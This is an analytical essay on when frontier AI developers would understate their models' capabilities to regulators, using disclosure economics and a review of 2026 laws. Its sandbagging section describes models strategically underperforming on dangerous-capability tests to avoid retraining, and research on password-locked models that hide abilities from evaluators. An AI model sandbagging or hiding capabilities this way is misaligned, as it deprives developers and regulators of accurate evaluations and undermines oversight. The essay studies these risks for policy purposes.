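# When a frontier AI developer would understate its capabilities, and how that could be detected

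## What it means for a developer to understate its capabilities

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. It understates its capabilities when it leads an audience, such as a regulator or its own investors, to believe that its systems can do less than it knows, or has good reason to believe, they can do. This is hard for outsiders to notice because they can try the products a developer sells but not the models it keeps in house. Even with the products, the developer has usually run more tests, with better access, than anyone else.

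Critics more often accuse AI companies of exaggerating their models' capabilities, which is reasonable because exaggeration helps sell them. Understatement became a concern once developers' own policies, and now some laws, attached expensive duties to particular levels of ability. A company that measures its model at such a level has a reason to prefer a lower score.

### How developers find out what a model can do

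A developer trains a large AI model on an enormous body of data rather than designing its abilities one by one, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. These tests are called capability evaluations, and they focus especially on dangerous fields such as cyberattack or biology. For example, an evaluator might give the model a program with a known security flaw and count how often the model writes working attack code.

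A model's score depends partly on how it is tested. A model will often do better with a carefully written prompt, software tools, several attempts, or further training on similar tasks. Drawing out a model's best performance in these ways is called elicitation. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or that the testers didn't try hard enough. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI companies use their own models internally, warns that failing to find a capability does not show that the model lacks it.

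These scores affect decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a law or a company's own policy requires extra safeguards, reports or limits. A developer's published policy tying safeguards to thresholds is called its safety framework. Anthropic's framework, for example, has one threshold for help with making existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with making novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026, Anthropic applied both to a new model, Claude Mythos 5, and published its reasoning in its *System Card* (2026). A system card is a long document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but admitted that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

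Anthropic reached its verdict on CB-2 by interpreting its own tests, and it chose to disclose its doubts. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could have understated its model's capabilities by omitting those doubts, without changing any test scores.

### Ability, knowledge and statement

What a system can do, what its developer knows it can do, and what the developer tells a given audience can all differ. Suppose a developer tests its model on 100 practice computer networks, and its safety framework requires costly safeguards once a model can break into 50 of them. With the best possible elicitation, the model would break into 70. In the developer's own tests it broke into 60, but the developer reports 40 to the regulator.

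The understatement is the 20 networks between what the developer knows and what it says. The other 10, between what the model can do and what the developer knows, are ignorance. Every developer has some of that, because nobody ever finds the best possible prompt. (Real capability is not a single number, of course, and a developer can be candid about biology while shading the truth about hacking.)

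A developer's ignorance of what its model can do is not always innocent, though. Sometimes the model has an ability that no one thought to test for, or that only a later elicitation technique brings out. Sometimes the developer was careless and gave the model only one attempt at each task because the launch date was close. And sometimes the ignorance is deliberate. Managers suspect that the model would pass 50, so they stop the testing at 40, and the company can then truthfully say that it has never measured anything higher.

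This last case is why the definition of understatement has to include what the developer has good reason to believe. If only measured results counted, a company could avoid understatement entirely by refusing to test its models. In practice, what counts as good reason can be disputed. Presumably a hunch is not enough, but a memo from the testing team predicting that two more weeks of elicitation would take the model past the threshold is.

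Developers may also know least about the capabilities of their internal models, which outsiders see least. Stix and colleagues suspect that developers test models for internal use less systematically than models for release, and so learn what the internal ones can do partly by using them. They concede that there is little public evidence either way.

A developer can understate its capabilities to one audience and not to another. It might give government testers its full results, customers a summary, and rivals nothing. It might also play down a model's hacking ability to a regulator while playing it up to a military customer. Anyone accusing a developer of understatement therefore needs to say who was misled.

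### From silence to false reports

A developer can leave people underestimating its systems in at least five ways, listed here from the mildest to the most serious. The example for each is the model that broke into 60 networks.

The mildest form of understatement is withholding, where the developer keeps the model in house and doesn't talk about it. The developer has said nothing false, and its secrecy is lawful unless a law or contract requires disclosure. Companies keep secrets like this all the time.

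Selective disclosure goes further. For example, a developer might publish its model's middling biology scores but leave out the hacking results. The published scores are all true, and this too is often lawful, but it misleads readers who reasonably assume the published results are complete. If the developer owes someone a full account, the omission may break the law.

In deliberately weak elicitation, the developer tests the model in a way it knows will produce a low score. Suppose its team knows that the model needs a command line and ten attempts per network to score 60. The team tests it with one attempt and no command line, gets 40, and reports 40 as what the model can do. The understatement is hard to prove from the paperwork because the team did run the test and the model did score 40.

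A developer can also understate its capabilities by giving evaluators a weaker model than the one its own engineers use. It could give them an early version, or one with filters that block hacking tasks.

Last come false reports: the developer measured 60 and writes down 40.

Lawful secrecy covers withholding results and a good deal of selective disclosure. It does not cover other forms of understatement, in which the developer uses a test result to make people believe something it knows is false. Whether a court would punish this depends on the audience. A rigged score in a blog post may break no law, but the same score in a filing that a regulator requires probably would.

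The release of Mythos 5 shows that whether a developer understates a model's capabilities can depend on how it labels its test results. Anthropic issued the model in two configurations with the same underlying weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a model can do). Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra classifiers, programs that detect requests about risky subjects and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On tests of skills such as writing exploits, Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8. Someone who ran hacking tests on Fable 5 alone would therefore have measured the older model's ability. Anthropic did not mislead anyone this way, since it stated throughout the system card which configuration it had tested, and that the results came from the final versions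 unless it noted otherwise. Without those labels, the Fable 5 figures would have been a clear example of understating capabilities by testing a weaker version.

In the other episode, which is less clear-cut, Anthropic decided to limit Fable 5's help with building frontier AI models, out of concern about speeding up other developers that might lack comparable safeguards. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quoted the original system card's statement that these limits would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic would weaken Fable 5's answers by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, rather than pass the requests to another model. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that the company had changed course within two days of the card's publication. Anthropic rewrote the card to describe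 a safeguard that passes these requests to an Opus model.

Anthropic's original policy was candid with people who had read the card, who knew that Fable 5 would perform below its real ability on this work, but for a short while it misled people who hadn't. An engineer who tried the model on a training pipeline without reading the card would have underestimated it, because nothing on the screen showed that its performance was reduced. The purpose was to deny help to competitors, and nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted anyone to underrate the model, but the effect on that engineer's estimate would have been the same as if it had.

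### Sandbagging by developers and by models

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) defines sandbagging as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation", whether by the system's developers or by the system itself. Because the underperformance must be strategic, a model that does badly only because the test was poorly designed has not sandbagged, and neither has its developer.

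Developer sandbagging is when a developer deliberately makes an evaluation understate what its model can do. Weak elicitation and testing a weaker version of the model both count if the developer intends the low score. Model sandbagging is when a model strategically underperforms without its developer intending it to. A model might do this if, for example, training had left it with goals of its own and it worked out that a high score on a hacking test would lead the developer to retrain it.

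A low score looks the same from outside whether the model sandbagged or the developer understated its capabilities, but the responsibility is different. When a model sandbags, the developer is deceived too, so this is another source of the ignorance described above. In this case, the company understates the model's capabilities only if staff see signs of sandbagging and the company reports the low score anyway. Developers look for such signs. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 has a section on potential sandbagging in dangerous-capability tests.

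Van der Weij and colleagues also showed that sandbagging is technically feasible. They prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of the time, to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. They then trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and the models also did this on a standard test of hazardous knowledge that the researchers had not used in training. They could also steer a model towards a chosen score. They had only mediocre success in getting a password-locked model to imitate a weaker model's answers, and a poor imitation is easier to detect.

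A dishonest developer could use the password trick by sending evaluators the locked model and giving its own staff the password. Testers have some methods for exposing such a lock, such as training the model further. The experiments show that the trick is possible, but they are not evidence of whether any company has tried it.

### The gap between internal and public models

Understatement matters more because developers don't release everything they have, so outsiders can't always check a company's statements against its products. Developers often use a model inside the company, which is called internal deployment, long before they release it, and sometimes they never release it. Stix and colleagues collected what was publicly known about this practice by early 2025. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a system for generating speech, in late 2022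 and kept it internal for more than a year. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, August 2025), Delaney and Acharya gave a name to the gap between the models a developer has internally and those it has released. Their example was an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the company did not plan to release for months. They expected the gap to widen as models became useful for AI research, because a developer has little reason to sell its competitors a tool that speeds up its own work.

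By late 2026 the gap between developers' internal and public models seems to have widened a good deal. According to the more than two dozen sources for an Axios story published on 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have made public, and people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal for good. Public evidence supports the sources, though they are anonymous and many are alarmed, so their descriptions may be somewhat exaggerated. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Six days after the Axios story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused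 the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

Withholding a model is not in itself understatement. During its pause, Anthropic said publicly that it was holding models back, and it had already shown what one of them could do, so nobody who followed the news would conclude that Fable 5 was its best model. A developer that withheld a model would be understating its capabilities if it told a regulator that its public model was its strongest, or let that belief stand when it had a duty to correct it. Outsiders can't easily check the capabilities of a model that is never released, and may have little to go on besides the developer's own account.

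News searches up to early December 2026 found no established case of a frontier developer deliberately understating its capabilities. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a competent deception would leave reporters little to find. The closest public dispute is over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, which Chan (2026) covered in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety but, in Chan's account, did not accuse it of misreporting what its models can do.

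## A simple model of when understating pays

Suppose the developer whose model broke into 60 practice networks is deciding whether to announce that it managed only 40. Reporting 60 would trigger costly safeguards. A company that cared only about money would compare what it gains from the lower figure with what it loses, taking the truthful report as the baseline. Understating pays when

R + C > M + D + pF

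The letters stand for the following.

- R is the regulatory cost the developer avoids. Above 50 networks, it might have to rebuild the security of its data centres and delay a launch by three months.
- C is the gain from rivals not knowing. Rivals do sometimes react to news of each other's progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.
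- M is the market value lost by looking weaker. Investors who see a score of 40 may pay less for shares in the next funding round.
- D is the cost of keeping up the pretence. Staff have to maintain a weakened model for outside testers, keep two sets of results, and make sure the product never performs suspiciously well in public.
- p is the chance of discovery. A tester might resign and talk to a journalist, or a customer might notice that the model can do more than the company reported.
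- F is the loss if that happens: fines, cancelled contracts, lawsuits from investors who sold their shares too cheaply, and a regulator that doubts the company's later reports.

Suppose R is 300, C is 100, M is 250, D is 20 and F is 1,000, all invented figures in millions of dollars. Ignoring the risk of discovery, the developer gains 300 + 100 − 250 − 20 = 130 by understating. The expected loss from discovery is p times 1,000, so understating pays only if p is below 13%.

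The answer depends heavily on M and F. This table gives the chance of discovery below which understating pays, with R, C and D unchanged.

| | F = 500 | F = 1,000 | F = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 100 | 56% | 28% | 5.6% |
| M = 250 | 26% | 13% | 2.6% |
| M = 350 | 6% | 3% | 0.6% |

If M is 380 or more, the developer gains nothing from understating, even if nobody could find out. A developer that urgently needs new investment may be in that position, while M would be much smaller for one with several years of funding. If F is below 130, understating pays even when discovery is certain, because the penalty is smaller than the profit.

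The 13% limit also assumes that the developer keeps its 130 million after discovery and pays F on top. If it lost the 130 million too, the limit would fall to 11.5%. p is the chance of discovery over the whole life of the deception, so a 5% chance each year comes to about 14% over three years. The limit also depends on the developer's attitude to risk. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical study of how to design rules for AI providers, assumes that providers maximise their expected payoff but acknowledges that real ones may be risk-averse or not fully rational. A small developer that a billion-dollar loss would bankrupt might not understate its capabilities even if the chance of discovery were only 5%.

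For lawful withholding, D and F are both close to zero, so silence looks better than a false report. But whether silence yields any R depends on how the regulator interprets it.

### Why silence can give a developer away

Two economists argued that a sensible audience will assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that might each hold anything from zero to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If he announces "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty.

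In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for what he called games of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker. One of his examples was a regulated firm and its regulator. The decision-maker responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the interested party does best by disclosing everything.

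High capability is bad news for an AI developer facing a regulator, because it leads to more expensive safeguards. Suppose there are three developers, with low, medium and high capability. The regulator knows there is one of each but not which is which. If it knew, it would impose safeguards costing them $0, $150 million and $300 million respectively. When a developer is silent about its capability, the regulator sets safeguards to match the average of the developers it expects to be silent.

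If all three stay silent, each pays 150 million. The low-capability developer would pay nothing if it proved its capability, so it does. The two still silent would then pay an average of 225 million each, so the medium-capability developer prefers to prove its capability and pay 150 million. Only the high-capability developer is still silent, and the regulator, which can work this out in advance, charges it the full 300 million. Economists call this process unravelling. When it is complete, R is zero for a developer that merely stays silent.

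Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. In this setting it would add nothing, because everyone discloses anyway. But the setting is demanding, since claims must be truthful and anyone must be able to check them at no cost.

### Where the unravelling stops

Proving a model's limits is often expensive, because the developer has to pay for outside testing and let the testers see things it would rather keep secret. Suppose this costs 160 million dollars. The medium developer would then pay 310 million in total if it proved its capability, which is more than the 300 million it would face if the regulator took it for the most capable of the three. So it stays silent whatever the regulator believes, and the high-capability developer can stay silent too without being identified, paying 225 million at most. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia worked out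 the general case in 1983. As Richarson (2001) summarises the result in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news has to be before a firm will disclose it.

In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs every firm the same amount, but leading AI developers may have more to lose by disclosing. In Ding's model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its AI system is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning doesn't reveal how advanced the laboratory is, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a reason to speed up. A faster rival does more harm to a laboratory with a valuable lead. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of the advanced laboratories with such evidence publish it, compared with 28% of the less advanced ones. The parameters are invented, so the direction of this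 difference is more informative than its size.

Unravelling also stops when the audience can't tell whether a silent company has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this idea to explain why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release wouldn't hurt the business. Investors can't be sure that the manager has a forecast, so they can't treat silence as proof of a bad one.

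Suppose that proof is again free, that each developer is equally likely to have low, medium or high capability, and that half of all developers have not yet tested their models and so have nothing to report. Tested developers with low or medium capability will still disclose. But the silent group now contains all the untested developers, whose average is 150 million, as well as the tested developers with high capability. The group's average is 187.5 million, so a highly capable developer saves 112.5 million by keeping quiet. This is a motive for the deliberate ignorance described earlier. A rule that made every developer run the tests, and let the regulator confirm that it had, would remove the excuse of not having tested.

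The most awkward problem for AI is that low capability is hard to prove. A developer can prove its model can break into a network by having it do so, but a failed attempt doesn't prove the model can't. In Grossman's example, the seller with good news says "at least six apples", and the buyer can count them. A developer with good news for its regulator has to say "at most 40 networks", and nobody can count the networks the model might have broken into with better elicitation.

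Milgrom acknowledged that his result relies on a strong assumption about the audience. The buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A regulator usually can't, and if no developer can prove low capability, the unravelling never starts. All three developers in the example then still pay 150 million for safeguards, which saves the most capable one 150 million and leaves the least capable one paying for safeguards it doesn't need. Honest developers with weaker models therefore have a financial interest in better capability evaluations, though I would not expect them to lobby openly for these by saying that their models are weak.

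A regulator may be able to verify any result but lack the time to review them all. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data, and found that the seller reports the most favourable items. The buyer expects this and assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. By the same logic, if a developer has 30 test results and the regulator can review only ten, the developer would hand over the ten lowest scores. This selective disclosure misleads only a regulator that assumes the ten scores are typical.

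Grossman's remedy for cases where the seller can't prove quality in advance is a warranty. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and the promise costs less if the car is good. A developer could similarly agree to pay a large penalty if its model turned out to be much more capable than reported. It would be volunteering for a higher F, which costs an honest developer little but a dishonest one a lot. The promise is only worth something if outsiders would notice the extra capability and the developer could afford to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal analysis of liability insurance for frontier AI, discusses whether these companies will be "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay the damages they owe.

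### One statement, two audiences

Investors read silence in the opposite way from regulators. High capability is good news to investors, so they infer that a developer that says nothing about its model probably has a weak one. If both audiences were as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer, regulators would treat a silent developer's model as dangerous and investors would treat it as weak.

Speaking publicly doesn't solve this, because everyone hears the same figure. Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein (1988), in *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets*, studied a firm whose financing arrangements are visible both to investors and to a second party, such as a competitor. They found that, with the second party watching, the reasonable outcomes are often all "pooling" ones, in which firms with good and bad prospects do the same thing and observers learn nothing from it. Earlier work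 had concentrated on outcomes in which these firms act differently and so reveal their prospects. If a similar result held with a regulator as the second party, developers with very different capabilities would publish much the same bland statement.

A dishonest developer could try to avoid M by reporting a score of 40 to the regulator and privately telling investors it is 60. If the investors believe it, M drops to zero and the gain before discovery rises from 130 million to 380 million. Understating would then pay at any p below 38%. But p would rise too, because two documents would contradict each other and more people would have seen the true score. With F at 1,000 million, reporting different scores is more profitable than reporting 40 to both only if it adds less than 25 percentage points to p. F might also rise, since two inconsistent statements are better evidence of intent than one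 low score.

A second listener can make a speaker more honest or less. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed this for statements that nobody can verify and that don't themselves affect the speaker's payoff. A developer tempted to report 40 to its regulator might decide against it if investors were also listening. A developer willing to report 60 to the regulator in confidence might give a vaguer answer if rivals could hear.

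The balance changes when the speaker can prove its claims. *Lobbying with two audiences*, a later comparison of public and private communication, finds that both audiences can then learn the full truth in private when neither would in public, but never the reverse. Whenever this happens, the speaker is better off communicating in public. So a regulator may learn more from confidential reports, but it shouldn't count on developers to ask for them.

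In Ding's example, when laboratories can only warn publicly, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. When they can also report confidentially to the people who would fix the problem, that figure falls to 8%, and the share of advanced laboratories reporting their evidence by either route rises from 18% to 31%. Confidentiality reduces C, which concerns rivals, but it doesn't reduce R if the people who receive the report also impose the safeguards.

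### Who inside the company decides

The inequality treats the company as one person weighing gains against losses. In a real company, different people gain and lose, and the person who writes the report may face quite different odds from the shareholders.

A head of testing whose bonus depends on a June launch might choose weak elicitation even when understating is a bad bet for the company. A score of 40 gets the model out on time, and most of F would fall on the company, perhaps after she has left. She might mislead the chief executive too. Lawyers have more reason to worry about F. This could make them insist on accurate filings, but could also lead them to advise engineers not to write down predictions that the model will pass the threshold, which protects the company by keeping it ignorant.

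Executives who own shares or are about to raise money tend to give M extra weight, which pushes them towards exaggeration. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, modelled managers who give up good investments to make current earnings look better. Investors expect this and discount the earnings they see. The managers do it anyway, because investors would discount honest earnings too. Developers and regulators could end up in the same position. If a regulator assumed that every developer understated its score by 20 networks, it would read an honest report of 60 as 80, and even a developer that expected to fool nobody would have a reason to report 40.

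Researchers often want the opposite of what the company wants. Some want credit for a record result, and others think outsiders need to know about a danger. Tomek Korbak's dispute with OpenAI suggests that staff and management can disagree sharply about what an outside evaluator should be told.

These disagreements also affect p. Suppose that everyone who knows the true score has a 2% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. If six people know, the chance that it gets out is about 11%, and the developer in the original example would still understate. With seven, the chance rises to just over 13%, which is enough to deter it. Rigging an evaluation of a frontier model could easily involve more than seven people, though most of them might not know what their part of the work was for.

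## Rules that make capability costly to admit

How much a developer saves by reporting 40 networks instead of 60 depends on how the rules treat different scores. Suppose a rule requires nothing below 50 and $300 million of safeguards at 50 or above. A developer that reports 51 instead of 60 saves nothing, while one that reports 49 instead of 50 saves the whole $300 million. Economists call a jump in cost like this a notch.

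A notch mostly tempts developers slightly above it. If the threshold is 50 networks, a developer whose model can break into 52 has to hide only three to fall below it, which a slightly less thorough test would do. A developer at 95 would have to hide 46, and its customers would probably notice. A sliding scale would remove the jump at the threshold. If every network added $5 million of safeguards, hiding three would save only $15 million. But the developer at 95 would now save $100 million by reporting 75, which would have saved it nothing under the notch. A sliding scale is also hard to apply to duties that can't be scaled, such as publishing a safety framework.

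### Compute, test scores and official judgement

Most AI laws so far set their thresholds in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate this before the model exists, and elicitation doesn't affect it. A developer near the threshold might train a little less, or leave some operations out of the count, such as those used to generate synthetic training data. It has no reason to make the model do badly on a hacking test, because the test doesn't decide whether the law applies.

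If the threshold is a test score, the developer has a reason to use weak elicitation, test a weaker version of the model, or stop the tests early. A score is closer to what regulators care about, but the developer has far more control over it.

Sometimes an official decides which models to restrict, with no numerical threshold. A developer that wants to avoid restriction then has to manage the official's impression of its model, and might leave its most striking demonstration out of a briefing. But an official who feels deceived can retaliate in ways that no statute sets out, so discretion also gives developers a reason to be open.

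### The laws in December 2026

The main rules differ in what triggers them and in how much a breach could cost.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the European Commission | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
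| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, incidents and risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Similar, with incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
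| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of cyber capability | None; developers may give the government early access | None |

A developer can't build a competitive frontier model today without crossing the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it. But the same article lets the developer argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The developer then needs evidence that its model can't do much, and a weak test would supply it. The Commission can reject the argument or evaluate the model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers, including for answering its requests with incorrect or misleading information.

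The EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one voluntary way to comply with the Act. Most leading Western developers signed it, though Meta refused. Signatories define risk levels by what a model can do, and agree to test with state-of-the-art elicitation so that they don't underestimate it. A signatory that gave its model one attempt per network and no command line would struggle to claim it had met that standard, even if it reported the score accurately.

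California took a different approach with SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the state as trusting developers to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The checking is the less developed part, and the report recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

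Two parts of SB 53 bear directly on understatement. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, including models the public may never see, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so a developer can report a dangerous internal model without telling its rivals. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, except those made reasonably and in good faith. Reporting a score of 40 after measuring 60 would probably violate this ban if the score mattered to such a risk. It is less clear whether weak elicitation would, because the law leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

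If understating avoids $300 million of safeguards, as in the example, a $1 million fine does little to deter it, and most of the deterrence has to come from lost contracts, lawsuits and distrust. The EU's maximum fine is much higher, at €600 million for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover. New York's legislature first passed fines ten times as large as those now in the RAISE Act, but even $10 million would have been minor for a frontier developer.

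### A federal threshold that nobody outside can see

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

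The details were to come in a voluntary framework, which officials finished by the 1 August deadline but did not publish. The threshold itself is classified, and the government shares it with developers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy, which published *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), sued in September to obtain the framework. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had still declined to produce key documents.

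Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold can still improve its odds of falling below it with each point it takes off its score. If officials tell the leading developers roughly where the threshold is, secrecy mainly keeps outsiders from noticing when a model scores just under it. A proposal published in Tech Policy Press would keep the tests classified but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face review.

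Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites sources who had heard about the framework as saying that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either term. If officials interpret "state-of-the-art" as a comparison with other developers, a company could avoid review by looking slightly behind its rivals, however dangerous its model was. The White House also reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models close to their release versions rather than early ones. That makes it harder to send a weak early version but does little to reveal models a company plans to keep in house.

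Since the scheme is voluntary, a developer can also avoid it without misleading anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow. It added that developers who do take part may face more probing questions about their training data and internal tests. A candid developer may therefore face more scrutiny even if the review ends in approval.

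The White House and industry later reached an accord that is also nonbinding, which Robles (2026) reported in September in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Developers are to hire external safety auditors by its first deadline, the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### The removal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

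On 9 June 2026, a week after the president signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

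Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find them too, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the level of ability described in the report behind the directive.

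Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the models had been offline for nearly three weeks.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

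One interpretation is that the government punished Anthropic for showing how capable its models were. A senior official gave Lawrence (2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) a different explanation, that Anthropic had damaged the government's trust by responding recklessly to reported vulnerabilities.

The timing supports the official's account. Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model's hacking ability in April, and in the weeks before the June launch it worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards. Officials therefore knew roughly how strong the models were before the release, but acted only after someone reported a jailbreak. They later cleared the same two models for wider use. Concern about capability alone would not easily explain why the controls started when they did or ended so soon.

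But the official was explaining a decision the administration had already made, and Anthropic said in its statement that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. The two sides were also already in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that dispute may have made a harsh response more likely, whatever Anthropic did about the jailbreak.

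GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that capability itself was a disadvantage. OpenAI had briefed the government before launch, and no official publicly accused it of recklessness, but it still could not launch the model openly for twelve days. Strong capabilities seem to have brought both companies under scrutiny, and the government probably treated Anthropic more harshly because it distrusted the company.

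A developer could take these events as a reason to understate its models' capabilities or as a reason to disclose them. OpenAI might have launched on schedule if it had shown officials less. But a company that hid a model's hacking ability and then suffered a public jailbreak would have given officials a much better reason to distrust it than Anthropic did. Neither episode shows a developer understating its models' capabilities.

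Several commentators concluded that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress, usually on the opposite side politically, largely agreed. If they are right, the table above omits an important federal consequence. The executive order carries no fines, but the Commerce Department used separate export control powers that in effect forced two flagship models offline.

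### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

A developer writes and enforces its own safety framework, and can amend it. Crossing one of the framework's thresholds can mean stricter security or a delayed launch, so the developer has the same reason to prefer a low score as it would under a law. It can also change the threshold instead of the score. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

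SB 53 makes these promises legally binding on large developers, who must follow the framework they publish and may not make false statements about whether they have. This gives developers more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to make them vague. It is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to add safeguards at "50 of 100 networks" than a promise to add them at "substantial cyber capability".

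Outsiders have disputed whether developers' tests can support a finding that a model is below a threshold. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He argued that the models often seemed to do well on the tests and that the companies usually didn't explain why the results still indicated safety, especially in biology and hacking. He also thought the companies elicited their models' abilities poorly and published too little for outsiders to tell how much this mattered. He was criticizing the quality of the evidence, and his argument doesn't depend on anyone having meant to mislead.

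In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the watchdog argued that this required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and it judged that the model could not. It based that judgment on proxies because it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

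### Firms below the line, and targets that rise

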